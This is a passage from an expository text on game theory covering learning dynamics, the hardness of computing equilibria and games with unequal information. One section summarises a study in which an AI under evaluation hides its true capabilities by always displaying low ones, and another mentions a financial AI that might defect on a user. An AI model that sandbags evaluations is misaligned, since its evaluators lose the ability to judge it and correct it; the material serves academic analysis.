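- If both figures are too high, the software keeps them separate and predicts 0.25 + 0.6 = 0.85 for a dry day, so its user opens.

The last case has probability 1/4, the assumed share of dry days on which the traders open. A trader who opens loses 2/3 on average, because the other trader usually stays at home.

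Noise can also remove a Nash equilibrium. In another of their examples, two people vote on a reform that passes only if both vote for it. If each is certain the other will vote against it, their own vote makes no difference, so voting against it is a best response for both. But if the software sometimes predicts a small benefit from voting for the reform, its user will sometimes do so, and unanimous opposition cannot last.

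These departures from equilibrium depend on the noise. Spiegler and Waizmann prove that if the software can treat every situation separately, any limit of play as the noise vanishes is a Nash equilibrium. They don't describe how people would reach their equilibrium through adjustment. The traders stay in it only because they rely on the software's predictions. If they tracked their own earnings, as Nash's participants do, they would discover that opening on dry days loses money.

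## When repeated adaptation reaches equilibrium and when it fails

In the inspection game, gradual best-response adjustment spirals in to the equilibrium, while the replicator dynamic circles it forever. So whether adaptation leads to equilibrium depends on how people learn as well as on the game. Most of the rules in this section describe two players who play each other repeatedly, rather than two large populations.

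### Fictitious play

George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1949 to compute solutions to games. Each player treats the other's past choices as a sample from a fixed mixed strategy. If Bob has violated k times in n rounds, Ann's conjecture is that he will violate with probability k/n, and she best-responds to it in the next round. Bob does the same with her inspections. Neither plans ahead or considers the other's payoffs.

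Suppose Ann inspects and Bob violates in round 1, and an indifferent player repeats their last choice. After that, Ann inspects when Bob has violated in more than 1/5 of past rounds, and Bob violates when Ann has inspected in fewer than 1/4 of them.

| Rounds | Ann | Bob | Inspections so far | Violations so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | inspects | violates | 100% | 100% |
| 2–6 | inspects | complies | 100% | 17% |
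| 7–25 | does not inspect | complies | 24% | 4% |
| 26–31 | does not inspect | violates | 19% | 23% |
| 32–34 | inspects | violates | 26% | 29% |
| 35–51 | inspects | complies | 51% | 20% |
| 52–105 | does not inspect | complies | 25% | 10% |
| 106–119 | does not inspect | violates | 22% | 20% |
| 120–125 | inspects | violates | 26% | 24% |
| 126–151 | inspects | complies | 38% | 20% |

The frequencies approach 1/4 and 1/5 in ever smaller swings. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies approach equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game. The inspection game is not zero-sum, but her theorem still applies, because fictitious play depends only on best responses. Ann and Bob would have the same best responses in a zero-sum game that paid Ann 11 for catching a violation, −4 for a wasted inspection, −5 for a missed violation and 0 otherwise.

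However, only the long-run frequencies converge. From round 52 to round 105 Ann never inspects, yet Bob complies every time because he is still counting her earlier inspections. If he had looked at only the last ten rounds, he would soon have started violating and gained 1 each time. Fictitious play is therefore plausible only for players who don't notice such patterns.

Common belief in rationality excludes none of the six strategies in Myerson's game, but fictitious play can still lead the players to an equilibrium. If they start with a and d, they reach the equilibrium (b, e) in round 9 and stay there. Once both players choose their strategies in a strict equilibrium, each further round gives them more reason to choose those strategies again.

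Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that fictitious play can also fail completely. In a version of his example, Rowena and Colin each choose 1, 2 or 3. Rowena wins 1 if their numbers match. Colin wins 1 if his number is one step ahead of hers, where 1 comes after 3. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each number with probability 1/3.

If both start with 1, Colin moves to 2, Rowena eventually follows him, Colin moves to 3, and so on around the circle. Each player switches only after the other's new choice outweighs the old ones in the record, so the blocks of identical rounds keep getting longer, in the long run by about 47 per cent each time. The latest blocks always make up a large part of the record, so the frequencies never settle.

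Similar cycles occur in nature. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* gives the example of the side-blotched lizard, whose males come in three colours. Orange males dominate blue ones, blue males cooperate to keep out yellow ones, and yellow males sneak past orange ones. The proportions of the three colours rise and fall in turn.

### Bayesian learning

In fictitious play, Ann assumes that Bob's behaviour never changes. A more sophisticated Ann would consider many rules that Bob might be following, including rules that react to her own choices, and update her beliefs about them by Bayes' theorem. Such a rule is a strategy for the repeated game, and it specifies what Bob does after every possible history. Bob's choices may change as he learns, but his strategy stays the same, so Ann has something fixed to learn about.

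Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that such players eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. They assumed that each player best-responds to their beliefs and gives probability 0 only to events in the infinite sequence of play that really have probability 0. Under the second assumption, each player's forecasts approach the true probabilities along the path that play actually takes. Once both players' forecasts are nearly right, each is nearly best-responding to what the other will do.

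The repeated game may have equilibria very different from the one-shot equilibrium. Suppose Ann never inspects, and Bob violates once every ten days. If either departs from this pattern, both switch permanently to the one-shot equilibrium. Ann gets −0.3 a day on average and Bob gets 0.1, compared with −0.6 and 0 in the one-shot equilibrium. If they are patient enough, neither gains by departing, so these strategies form an equilibrium of the repeated game. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will approach.

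Kalai and Lehrer's condition also brings back a form of accuracy. Theorem A requires each player to be right about the other's conjecture. Kalai and Lehrer require only that players not rule out the truth at the start, but that truth includes the other player's entire strategy for responding to past play, which depends on the other player's beliefs.

Even beliefs that seem open-minded can fail this test. Suppose Bob thinks that Ann inspects with the same probability every day, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. He then gives positive probability to every finite record of inspections but probability 0 to each infinite one. If neither player randomizes, play follows a single infinite sequence, so Bob has given probability 0 to what actually happens. Two players with such beliefs who care only about today's payoff behave much as in fictitious play. Bob's estimate of the chance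 that Ann will inspect approaches 1/4, even though the players' rules already determine whether she will inspect tomorrow.

John Nachbar argued in 1997 that the difficulty is general. Suppose Bob cares only about today's payoff and follows a definite rule, and Ann can predict this rule and inspects exactly when it tells him to violate. If Bob's beliefs let him learn Ann's strategy, he would come to expect inspections on the days he violates and none on the days he complies. He would then do better by making the opposite choice, so his rule can be optimal only if his beliefs prevent him from learning to predict her. Nachbar showed that players whose beliefs cover a sufficiently rich set of strategies cannot always both learn to predict the strategies in that set and optimise within it.

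In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young found another obstacle when players don't know each other's payoffs. Suppose nature adds a small random amount to each player's payoffs once, before the first round, and each player sees only their own payoffs. After any history, Ann has a definite forecast of Bob's play, and the probability that her payoffs leave her exactly indifferent between her actions is zero. The same is true of Bob, so if both care only about today's payoff, each makes a definite choice every day. They can't both learn to predict these choices, because the choices would then form an equilibrium in pure strategies, and the game has none. Foster and Young showed that in some games even patient, perfectly rational players fail to predict each other, whatever learning rule they use. This problem doesn't arise with Harsanyi's changing moods, because each player gets a new mood every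 day, so definite choices still look random.

Thomas Norman replied to Nachbar in 2022 that players need to predict only the path that their own best responses lead to, not what would follow choices they never make. This makes learning possible in many games, but the conflict remains in a class he calls MM* games. Two payoffs define this class for each player:

- the lowest expected payoff to which the other player can hold them by mixing
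- the most they can get by committing to a definite choice when the other best-responds, with any tie broken against them

A game is MM* if the second payoff is below the first for every player. In the inspection game, the two payoffs are −0.6 and −1 for Ann but both 0 for Bob, so the game is not MM*. If Bob wanted only to harm Ann, his payoff would always be the negative of hers. Ann's two payoffs would stay the same, but Bob's would be 0.6 and 0, so the game would be MM*. Norman's reply therefore does not solve the problem in some of the simplest games of pure conflict.

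### Bayesian learning by AI agents

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) extends this line of work to language models. Kalai and Lehrer's players always choose a best response, but a language model samples its answers at random. Each of Kang's agents therefore samples one hypothesis about the opponent's strategy, according to the probabilities it currently assigns, and plays a best response to it.

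This can be a poor response to the agent's beliefs as a whole. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Kang proves that the loss is at most the probability that two hypotheses drawn independently from those beliefs would differ. If an agent gives one hypothesis probability 0.9 and another 0.1, the loss is at most 0.18. As the agent becomes sure of a single hypothesis, the loss goes to zero.

The convergence theorem for these agents assumes that:

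- the game is not MM*
- each agent considers a finite list of strategies that includes the opponent's true one
- every strategy on the list gives every action at least some fixed minimum probability
- the evidence from play keeps distinguishing the true strategy from the others

Then, with probability 1, play eventually gets as close as we like to a near-equilibrium of the rest of the repeated game and stays that close. Kang extends the result to agents who must learn their own payoffs from noisy observations.

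The second assumption gives the agents accuracy that they would otherwise have to find for themselves. It is also hard to reconcile with the third. If Bob's true strategy is on Ann's list, he must give every action some minimum probability, but a player who best-responds usually gives inferior actions probability 0. Kang suggests adding small random mistakes, but players who keep making them usually fall short of a best response by some fixed amount. Nachbar identified this kind of conflict between learning and optimising.

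In Kang's experiments, two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open-weight model, played each of five games against each other for 200 rounds. Kang compared three ways of choosing actions, scoring rounds 161 to 180 and averaging the scores over 20 runs. In one test, the agents could follow any of the equilibria that Kang had identified. In another, the prompt described a particular cooperative equilibrium and told each agent to strongly expect the other to follow it.

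| | Followed any listed equilibrium | Followed the described equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose directly** | 0–64.5% | 0% |
| **Predict the next move, then best-respond** | 100% | 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, 0% in the other games |
| **Draw a strategy, then plan ahead** | 87.8–100% | 92.5–98% |

When the agents had to learn their payoffs from noisy observations, those that planned ahead still followed the described equilibrium in 71 to 98 per cent of rounds. Agents using the other two methods almost never did.

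These results show that the method of reasoning matters a lot, but they are weaker evidence that independent agents would find an equilibrium by themselves. The agents were copies of one model, and in the second test the prompt gave them matching expectations, much as a convention would. All five games also have a pure-strategy equilibrium, so none tests the kind of cycle found in the inspection game.

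Kang also proves that if every agent predicts a single next move, best-responds to that prediction and eventually predicts correctly, play reaches a pure equilibrium of the one-shot game. The inspection game has no pure equilibrium, so two such agents can never both learn to predict each other in it.

### Learning without regret

Some learning rules need no beliefs about the other player. Ann's regret is the extra payoff she would have earned by always playing the one strategy that did best against Bob's actual choices. In the 151 rounds of fictitious play above, she earned −98 in total. Always inspecting would have earned her −91 and never inspecting −90, so her regret is 8, or about 0.05 per round.

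A no-regret rule guarantees that a player's average regret shrinks to zero whatever the other player does. Such rules must randomise, because an opponent who can predict a player's choices can keep that player's regret high. Multiplicative weights, for example, shifts probability towards strategies that would have done well so far. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) points out that the replicator dynamic is the limit of this rule as its steps become very small.

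If both players use no-regret rules, their average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of choices such that no player would do better, on average, by committing to one fixed strategy in advance. This convergence follows from the definition of regret. If each combination's probability is the share of rounds in which it occurred, a player's average regret is what they would have gained on average by committing to the best fixed strategy.

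Swap regret is a stricter measure because it allows Ann to replace each of her strategies separately. For example, she could change every day she inspected to a day without inspection and leave the other days unchanged. If both players' average swap regret shrinks to zero, average play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, in which no player wants to depart from an instruction after receiving it. The probabilities are again the shares of rounds, and the instructions are the choices each player made.

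Neither condition generally leads to Nash equilibrium, because players who learn from the same history can end up with correlated choices. In Shapley's game, suppose Rowena and Colin spent equal time on each of the six combinations in the cycle. Neither could gain by replacing one number with another, so their average play would be a correlated equilibrium. Each would win half the time, for an average payoff of 1/2, compared with 1/3 in the Nash equilibrium.

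In the inspection game, however, no-regret learning leads to the equilibrium frequencies. When a player has only two strategies, zero regret and zero swap regret impose the same conditions. For Ann and Bob, these are the four inequalities we derived earlier from a common prior, and their only solution is the distribution produced by the Nash equilibrium.

The averages also approach equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. Let v be the highest expected payoff Ann can guarantee, and suppose each player's average regret is at most ε. Ann's average payoff must be at least v − ε, because some fixed strategy would have earned at least v against Bob's average behaviour. Since Bob's regret is also at most ε, no fixed strategy of his would have lowered her average payoff by more than ε. Her average mixture therefore guarantees her at least v − 2ε, and a similar argument applies to Bob. As ε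 shrinks to zero, their average mixtures approach maximin strategies, which form an equilibrium.

### Rules that ignore the other player's payoffs

All these rules let a player adapt without considering the other's payoffs. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell call such rules uncoupled. In 2003, they proved that no smooth, deterministic uncoupled rule that depends only on current behaviour leads to Nash equilibrium in every game, even if we consider only games with a single equilibrium.

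The inspection game shows where the difficulty comes from. Let x be the inspection rate and y the violation rate, and suppose y = 1/5, so that Ann is indifferent. For any x strictly between 0 and 1, some penalty would make Bob indifferent at that inspection rate, and (x, 1/5) would then be the only equilibrium. A rule that always leads to equilibrium must leave Ann's rate unchanged at that point. Her rule ignores Bob's payoffs, so it must leave her rate unchanged at y = 1/5 whatever his penalty is. By the same argument, Bob's rate must stay unchanged whenever x = 1/4.

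Near the equilibrium, Ann's rate of change therefore depends, to a first approximation, only on how far Bob is from 1/5, and his depends only on how far she is from 1/4. Because neither player's own distance from equilibrium pulls them back, play at this level of approximation can circle the equilibrium or move away from it, but it cannot settle there. The argument doesn't apply to gradual best-response adjustment, which isn't smooth because Ann reverses direction abruptly when y crosses 1/5.

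The approximation alone doesn't rule out very slow convergence in the inspection game. Hart and Mas-Colell completed the proof with three-player games, where the same reasoning shows that play near the equilibrium must move away from it in at least one direction.

Randomness can help players reach equilibrium, but Hart and Mas-Colell showed in 2006 that if players react only to the current state of play, random uncoupled rules cannot guarantee convergence to a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) notes that this impossibility applies to games of almost any size. It holds even if we exclude games in which exact ties between payoffs cause the failure.

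### A game with a ring of equilibria

*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) drops the requirement that players ignore each other's payoffs. It covers any deterministic, continuous rule under which every equilibrium is a rest point. Such a rule counts as convergent only if there is a continuous measure of distance from equilibrium, called a Lyapunov function, that falls whenever play is not at an equilibrium. The measure must have the same value throughout any connected set of equilibria.

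They prove that no rule meets these requirements in the following game, which Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens introduced in 1986.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Middle** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

The game has six equilibria in pure strategies: top-left, top-right, middle-right, middle-centre, bottom-centre and bottom-left. Each differs from the next, and the last from the first, in only one player's strategy, and that player is indifferent between the two strategies. Any mixture of the two is therefore also an equilibrium, so the equilibria form a closed ring with six sides.

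If a convergent rule existed, it would continuously shrink the set of all pairs of mixed strategies into a narrow band around the ring while leaving every point of the ring in place. This is impossible because the ring has a hole and the full set does not. Similarly, one cannot push a solid disc into a thin band around its rim, with the rim held fixed, without tearing it.

The theorem is narrower than its title suggests, because the game is degenerate, meaning that it depends on exact ties between payoffs, and almost all games are nondegenerate. For every nondegenerate game, Milionis and colleagues describe a rule that converges by picking one equilibrium and moving straight towards it. Even in the ring game, as Biggar and colleagues note, some rules take play to an equilibrium from every starting point, but these rules don't meet the requirement that the measure be constant around the ring.

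Milionis and colleagues also extend the theorem to approximate equilibria. The extension covers a non-negligible set of games, but it requires every approximate equilibrium to be a rest point. That is a strong assumption, since a player at an approximate equilibrium may still gain by changing strategy.

The theorem doesn't apply to random rules either. Players who keep jumping to random strategies will eventually come as close as we like to an equilibrium, but this takes exponentially long, and they won't stay there unless their rule includes a condition for stopping.

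### The difficulty of computing an equilibrium

Players can't plausibly learn by moving straight towards an equilibrium, because they would already have to know where it is. Finding one is hard in general. NP-hardness, the usual way to describe hard problems, doesn't fit this task well because every finite game has an equilibrium and the only difficulty is finding it. In 2006, Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou showed that the task is complete for the class PPAD, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in the class. Other researchers soon proved this for two-player games.

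Computer scientists generally believe that no algorithm solves all PPAD problems in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If they are right, no adaptation process that a computer can simulate efficiently brings players to equilibrium within a reasonable time in every game. Otherwise, the computer could find an equilibrium quickly by simulating the players. This holds whether the players reason, imitate each other or follow a central planner.

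The hardness of computing an equilibrium doesn't rule out a process that always reaches one but sometimes takes exponentially many steps. In a February 2026 paper, Biggar and colleagues conjecture that no such process exists if each step must be easy to compute, unless every PPAD problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

They prove this for rules that move straight towards one equilibrium. A single step of such a rule gives a line on which the equilibrium must lie. Biggar and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for finding any equilibrium on a given line, so if the step were easy to compute, finding an equilibrium would be easy too. They also show that if a convergent rule and its Lyapunov function were both easy to compute, PPAD would equal a smaller class, which few researchers expect.

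The general conjecture remains open and may be hard to prove. The most common method would be to treat a hypothetical rule as a black box and query it at selected points to find an equilibrium. But if PPAD is hard, a rule can converge everywhere and still answer polynomially many queries without revealing where any equilibrium is.

The many mathematical results AI produced in autumn 2026 have not removed this barrier. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes a "quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD". Theorems of this type show that even approximate or partial solutions are hard to find, so this one strengthens the case that equilibrium is hard to compute. That hardness still depends on an unproved assumption. A proof that PPAD problems are hard would also prove that P is not equal to NP, and the complexity theorist Fortnow (2026) observed in *Open No More* that none of the AI results brings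 that question closer to an answer.

### Games in which adaptation supports equilibrium

Convergence results typically cover games with special structure. Biggar and colleagues list potential games, two-player zero-sum games, and two-player games in which one player has only two strategies.

In a potential game, a single function of everyone's choices rises whenever one player switches to a strategy that gives that player a higher payoff. If players make such switches one at a time, they must eventually stop at an equilibrium in pure strategies, because the function rises with each switch and there are finitely many combinations of choices. Rowena and Colin's coordination game is a potential game, with their shared payoff as the function. The inspection game is not, because its best responses form a cycle, and the function would have to rise at every step yet return to its starting value.

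Potential games offer the strongest support for Nash's mass-action interpretation, because the players' actual choices settle at an equilibrium. But which equilibrium they reach depends on where they start, and reaching it can take a long time. Fictitious play can need exponentially many rounds even when the players' interests coincide.

In zero-sum games and the inspection game, the long-run frequencies of play approach equilibrium under fictitious play or no-regret learning, but the players may keep cycling from day to day. Equilibrium can therefore help predict a firm's average behavior over the long run, but not what it will do tomorrow.

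Outside these classes, there is no general reason to expect adaptation to reach a Nash equilibrium. The *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) preprint cites simulations suggesting that chaotic behaviour is typical and can appear even when players have few strategies. Marco Pangallo, Torsten Heinrich and Doyne Farmer found in 2019 that cycles of best replies predict when six learning rules will fail to converge, so the payoffs often indicate whether players are likely to settle. No-regret learning still leads average play to a coarse correlated equilibrium in any finite game, but players' choices in such an equilibrium can be correlated, while Nash's definition requires them to be independent.

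## One-shot games in which one side is far better informed

Adaptation can correct mistaken beliefs only if people play often enough to notice them. In a one-shot game, players have to act on the beliefs they already hold, and one may know far more than the other. This gap in knowledge can concern four things, each of which affects the premises of Theorem A differently.

- *Payoffs or the state of the world.* Bob may know how much he would gain from a violation when Ann doesn't. The payoffs are then not mutual belief.
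- *The other player's beliefs and likely choice.* Bob may know what Ann expects of him while she is wrong about what he expects of her. The conjectures are then not mutual belief.
- *The available moves.* Bob may have an option that has never occurred to Ann. The theorem assumes that both players have the same table in mind, and here they don't.
- *Depth of reasoning.* Bob may be able to think several steps further than Ann. This contradicts no premise by itself, because the theorem uses only low orders of belief, but a player who stops early is likely to misjudge what a deeper reasoner expects.

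### When only one player is right about the other

Suppose Ann thinks Bob will violate with probability 0.1. She expects a payoff of −0.8 from inspecting and −0.3 from not inspecting, so she doesn't inspect. She also thinks Bob assigns probability 1/4 to an inspection. That belief would make him indifferent between violating and not violating, so she can believe he is rational whichever choice she expects him to make.

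In fact Bob knows her conjecture. He believes that she is rational, so he is certain that she won't inspect, and he violates. Ann gets −3 and Bob gets 1. Both players are rational, each believes that the other is, and both are sure of the payoffs. Only Ann's belief about what Bob expects is false, and that is enough to prevent an equilibrium.

Half of the proof of Theorem A still works, because Bob is right about Ann's conjecture. The other half fails because Ann assigns probability 0.9 to compliance, which is a bad choice for someone certain there will be no inspection.

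Ann would do badly with almost any other conjecture too. If she thinks the probability of a violation is above 1/5, she inspects, Bob foresees it and complies, and she gets −1. If she thinks it is below 1/5, she doesn't inspect, Bob foresees that and violates, and she gets −3. Both are worse than her equilibrium payoff of −0.6. Bob can predict her choice from her conjecture unless that probability is exactly 1/5.

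How much can a wrong conjecture cost in general? Let e be the total variation distance between Ann's conjecture and the true probabilities of Bob's choices, which is the largest error she makes about the probability of any set of choices. Let M be the difference between her highest and lowest payoffs. Then her loss, compared with the best she could have done, is at most 2eM:

1. Replacing her conjecture with the true probabilities changes the expected payoff of any strategy by at most eM.
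2. Under her conjecture, the strategy she chose was at least as good as the one that is really best.
3. Under the true probabilities, her strategy may be worth eM less than she thought and the best one eM more, so the shortfall is at most 2eM.

In the inspection game, M is 4. If Ann thinks that 15 per cent of firms violate and the true figure is 25 per cent, e is 0.1 and the bound is 0.8. Her actual loss is only 0.25, because not inspecting gives her −0.75 and inspecting would have given her −0.5. In the example above, Bob was certain to violate, so e was 0.9 and the bound was 7.2. That bound is uninformative, because the most Ann can lose through a mistake is 4, which is what she lost.

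The bound is reassuring only if Bob's behaviour doesn't depend on Ann's error. Suppose she thinks Bob will violate with probability 0.19, which is very close to the equilibrium value. She still doesn't inspect, and a Bob who knows this violates for certain, which makes her error 0.81. A slight error is nearly harmless when Ann faces a population of firms that know nothing about her, but it can harm her as much as being completely wrong when she faces one firm that knows exactly what she thinks.

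### Harsanyi's repair

Harsanyi introduced types to deal with players who don't know each other's payoffs. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) describes his method as turning uncertainty about the game into uncertainty about the other player's type. Chance first draws the types from a common prior, and each player learns only their own. A strategy specifies a choice for every type a player might have. In a Bayesian equilibrium, each type's choice is a best response, given what that type believes about the other player's types and what those types do.

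Suppose Bob is either tempted, with the payoffs in the original table, or scrupulous, preferring to comply whatever Ann does. The common prior gives probability 0.1 to his being tempted. A scrupulous Bob always complies, so the probability of a violation is at most 0.1. This is below the 1/5 at which Ann is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, so she never inspects, and a tempted Bob always violates. If the prior probability were 0.5 instead, a tempted Bob would violate with probability 2/5. The overall probability of a violation would again be 1/5, and Ann would inspect with probability 1/4.

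With a prior of 0.1, Ann stays away and gets −3 if Bob is tempted, the same payoff as when she misjudged what he expected. But this time she has correctly allowed for Bob knowing more than she does. Inspectors in her position average −0.3 by staying away and would average −0.8 by inspecting.

That depends on the prior being right. If 60 per cent of firms are tempted but Ann still thinks that 10 per cent are, she never inspects and averages −1.8, whereas she would have averaged 0.2 by inspecting. Harsanyi's method therefore still requires Ann to have accurate beliefs, but about how common each type is and what each type does, rather than about what this particular Bob expects.

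Game theorists disagree about whether rational players must have a common prior, even when the players are equally well informed. A large information gap makes the assumption harder to defend, because it often means that the players never had the same information. An inspector who has studied an industry for years may know what kinds of firm it contains, but one dealing with a new kind of firm can only guess, while the firm knows what it is.

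### An AI that misunderstands its test

Some beliefs fit no common prior. Foxabbott and colleagues give an example in which a human evaluates an AI system and then decides whether to deploy it. The AI has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise. It can display either level, and its payoff is 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if not.

The human is testing for honesty and can see the AI's real capabilities. For the human, deploying an honest AI is worth 1, deploying a dishonest one is worth -5, and not deploying is worth 0. The AI thinks it is being tested for dangerous capabilities. It believes that the human sees only the capabilities it displays, gains 1 from deploying a weak system and loses 5 from deploying a strong one. It also believes that the human shares this view of the situation. The human knows all of this.

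A common prior would have to give each situation a probability equal to the average probability that the AI gives it, weighted by how likely the AI is to be in each situation. Because the AI is certain that it is in a capability test whether or not it is in one, that average is zero for the honesty test. The prior would therefore have to rule out the situation that the two players are actually in.

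Foxabbott and colleagues represent such cases with influence diagrams, which use arrows to show what affects each decision and payoff and what each agent observes. In an ordinary diagram for several agents, everyone agrees on the picture, but in theirs each agent has its own, which includes the pictures it attributes to the others. In the AI's picture, it makes sense to always display low capabilities, and the human would then gain 0.9 · 1 − 0.1 · 5 = 0.4 on average from deploying it. In reality, when a highly capable AI follows this plan, the human sees the deception and rejects the AI. This outcome is not an equilibrium of either the honesty test or the capability test.

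The framework has a Nash equilibrium whenever it has finitely many pictures and choices and nobody forgets what they knew. But the equilibrium is much less convincing as a prediction of rational play. The human's equilibrium strategy must also specify what the human would do in the capability test. Since the human is certain there is no such test, any behaviour there counts as a best response, including a random choice. The AI may then be best-responding to a human who chooses at random in a test the AI believes is real, and nothing explains why it should expect random choices from someone it considers rational.

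As an alternative, Foxabbott and colleagues suppose that beliefs about beliefs stop at some finite depth, and they solve the game from the bottom up:

1. The AI thinks that the human expects it to display its true capabilities.
2. In the AI's picture, the human should therefore deploy it only if it displays low capabilities.
3. The AI's best response is always to display low capabilities.
4. The human, who can follow this reasoning, expects that display, checks it against the AI's real capabilities and deploys the AI only if the two match.

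This gives one clear prediction without assuming a common prior or that the AI is right. It also shows the value of deeper reasoning, since the human does well by knowing exactly where the AI's reasoning stops. In the guessing game from the experiments, where each player aims for half of the other's number, deeper reasoning helps only if a player knows where the other's reasoning stops. If Ann picks 25 because she expects 50, Bob should pick 12 or 13. If he reasons all the way to the equilibrium and picks 1, he does worse.

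Foxabbott and colleagues say that their solution respects common knowledge of rationality. That seems too strong for this example, because the chain of beliefs ends with a human who, in the AI's view, doesn't treat the AI as pursuing its own goals. Belief in rationality holds for a few orders and then stops, as in level-k reasoning, and the prediction depends on what the modeller assumes at the lowest level.

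### Equilibria of different games

*A Game-Theoretic Principle for Pricing Data as a Commodity* (Casaburi, Piccioli and Vivo, 2025) combines a large information gap with full equilibrium reasoning. Players bet on the next toss of what they take to be a biased coin. Everyone has a public record of past tosses, and one player also has a longer private record. The others don't suspect that anyone knows more. Each player works out a Nash equilibrium of the game as they see it and plays their own part in it. Casaburi and colleagues call this a subjective Nash equilibrium.

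In the model, if Rowena knows more than Colin, she knows his estimate of the coin's bias. Colin can't conceive of her advantage, so he thinks her estimate is the same as his. Better-informed players can therefore predict what worse-informed players will do, but not the reverse. To solve the model, one starts with the least informed players and works upwards, treating the choices of those below as fixed. The resulting combination of strategies need not be an equilibrium of any single game.

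In a three-player example, Rowena, Colin and Matt each pay 1 unit to bet on heads or tails, and those who guess correctly share the 3 units. If nobody is right, everyone gets their money back. Judging by the public record, the coin seems fair, so Colin and Matt each bet on heads with probability 1/2 and expect to break even. Rowena has a longer record, from which she estimates the probability of heads at 0.65. She bets on heads and expects to gain 0.225 units at the others' expense.

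Now suppose that Colin gets Rowena's full record too. Both bet on heads, and by their estimate each now loses 0.0125 on average, while Matt, who knows nothing, gains 0.025. Rowena and Colin have to share the pot when the coin lands heads, but Matt takes all of it when he has bet on tails and the coin lands tails. Casaburi and colleagues find the same effect in a small part of their five-player model and call it the "blessing of ignorance". The effect depends on the rule that everyone must bet, since Rowena and Colin would otherwise stay out.

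Rowena would not sell her record in this case. The sale would cost her 0.2375 and benefit Colin by only 0.1, so no price would suit both. The two would compete less if there were more uninformed players to exploit, and in one of Casaburi and colleagues' examples a sale becomes possible once there are at least 12 players. Rowena may even gain by giving Colin part of her record if that part leads him to bet against her, because they then never have to share the pot.

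The last result depends on the buyer not asking why the seller chose that part of the record. More generally, the model describes how rational players behave when they don't suspect that others know more, but people who trade for a living usually do. Casaburi and colleagues suggest extending the model so that uninformed players consider that others may be better informed. Those players would then need accurate beliefs about how common such opponents are and how they behave, as Harsanyi's method requires.

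### Moves that a player has not thought of

Being unaware of a move is different from thinking that nobody will use it. In the inspection game, suppose Bob can violate the rule and also tamper with the evidence, so that an inspection finds nothing. Tampering uses up part of his gain from the violation, so he gets 0.5 whether Ann inspects or not. Ann gets −3 if she stays away, and −4 if she inspects and finds nothing.

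| | Bob violates | Bob complies | Bob violates and tampers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann inspects** | 1, −3 | −1, 0 | −4, 0.5 |
| **Ann does not inspect** | −3, 1 | 0, 0 | −3, 0.5 |

If Ann has never thought of the third column, she may reason correctly about the original game and arrive at the probabilities 1/4 and 1/5. But Bob will never play as she expects, because tampering is better for him whatever she does.

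If Ann had considered tampering and given it probability 0, she would have made the same choice when maximising her expected payoff. The two cases differ when she tries to play safe. If she knows about tampering but thinks it unlikely, she can still allow for it. If she is unaware of it, she thinks that inspecting with probability 3/5, her maximin strategy in the original game, guarantees her −0.6. Against tampering, it gives her −3.6. She may suspect that Bob has options she hasn't thought of, but she can't work out which strategy is safest unless she knows what those options would do to her.

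### When one player can simulate the other

A player whose decisions come from a computer program may be predictable in a way that people are not. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up a fixed amount of payoff to learn what the other is about to do, for example by running a copy of the other's program. The simulator then plays a best response. The other player knows that they may be simulated but can't tell whether they have been.

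The main example is a game of trust. Alice can let a company's AI manage her savings of $100,000. If the AI cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000. If it defects, she loses everything and the company gets $150,000. Without simulation, she expects it to defect and keeps her money in the bank. If she can simulate the AI for $7,000, there is also an equilibrium in which the company has it defect 7 per cent of the time. Alice simulates it with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts it without simulating it. On average she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000.

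Kovařík and colleagues prove that if simulation takes few enough resources, it makes such an improvement possible in almost every game where lack of trust is the only obstacle. In zero-sum games, only the simulator can benefit. Simulation can also harm both players. In another of their examples, two people would profit from a joint business, but one could simulate the other's choice of password and steal the proceeds, so the other refuses to take part.

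The same method shows how prediction changes the inspection game. Suppose first that Ann can simulate Bob, and that simulating him lowers her payoff by c. If c is below 0.8, in equilibrium she simulates him with probability 1/4 and otherwise stays away, and he violates with probability c/4. As c falls, she doesn't simulate him more often, because her simulation rate has to keep Bob indifferent and his payoffs haven't changed. He violates less often, and her expected payoff rises from −0.6 towards 0.

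If Bob can simulate Ann at a cost c below 0.75, she inspects with probability 1 − c, while he simulates her with probability 1/3 and otherwise complies. The table compares these cases, for c = 0.4, with the example in which Ann didn't realise how much Bob knew.

| | Ann's expected payoff | Bob's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither can predict the other** | −0.6 | 0 |
| **Ann can simulate Bob, and he knows it** | −0.3 | 0 |
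| **Bob can simulate Ann, and she knows it** | −1 | 0 |
| **Bob can predict Ann, and she doesn't realise it** | −3 | 1 |

Being predictable lowers Ann's payoff by 0.4 if she knows about it, because she then inspects more often. If she doesn't know, she loses another 2, and only then does Bob gain. The worse-informed player can therefore lose more from misjudging the size of the information gap than from the gap itself.

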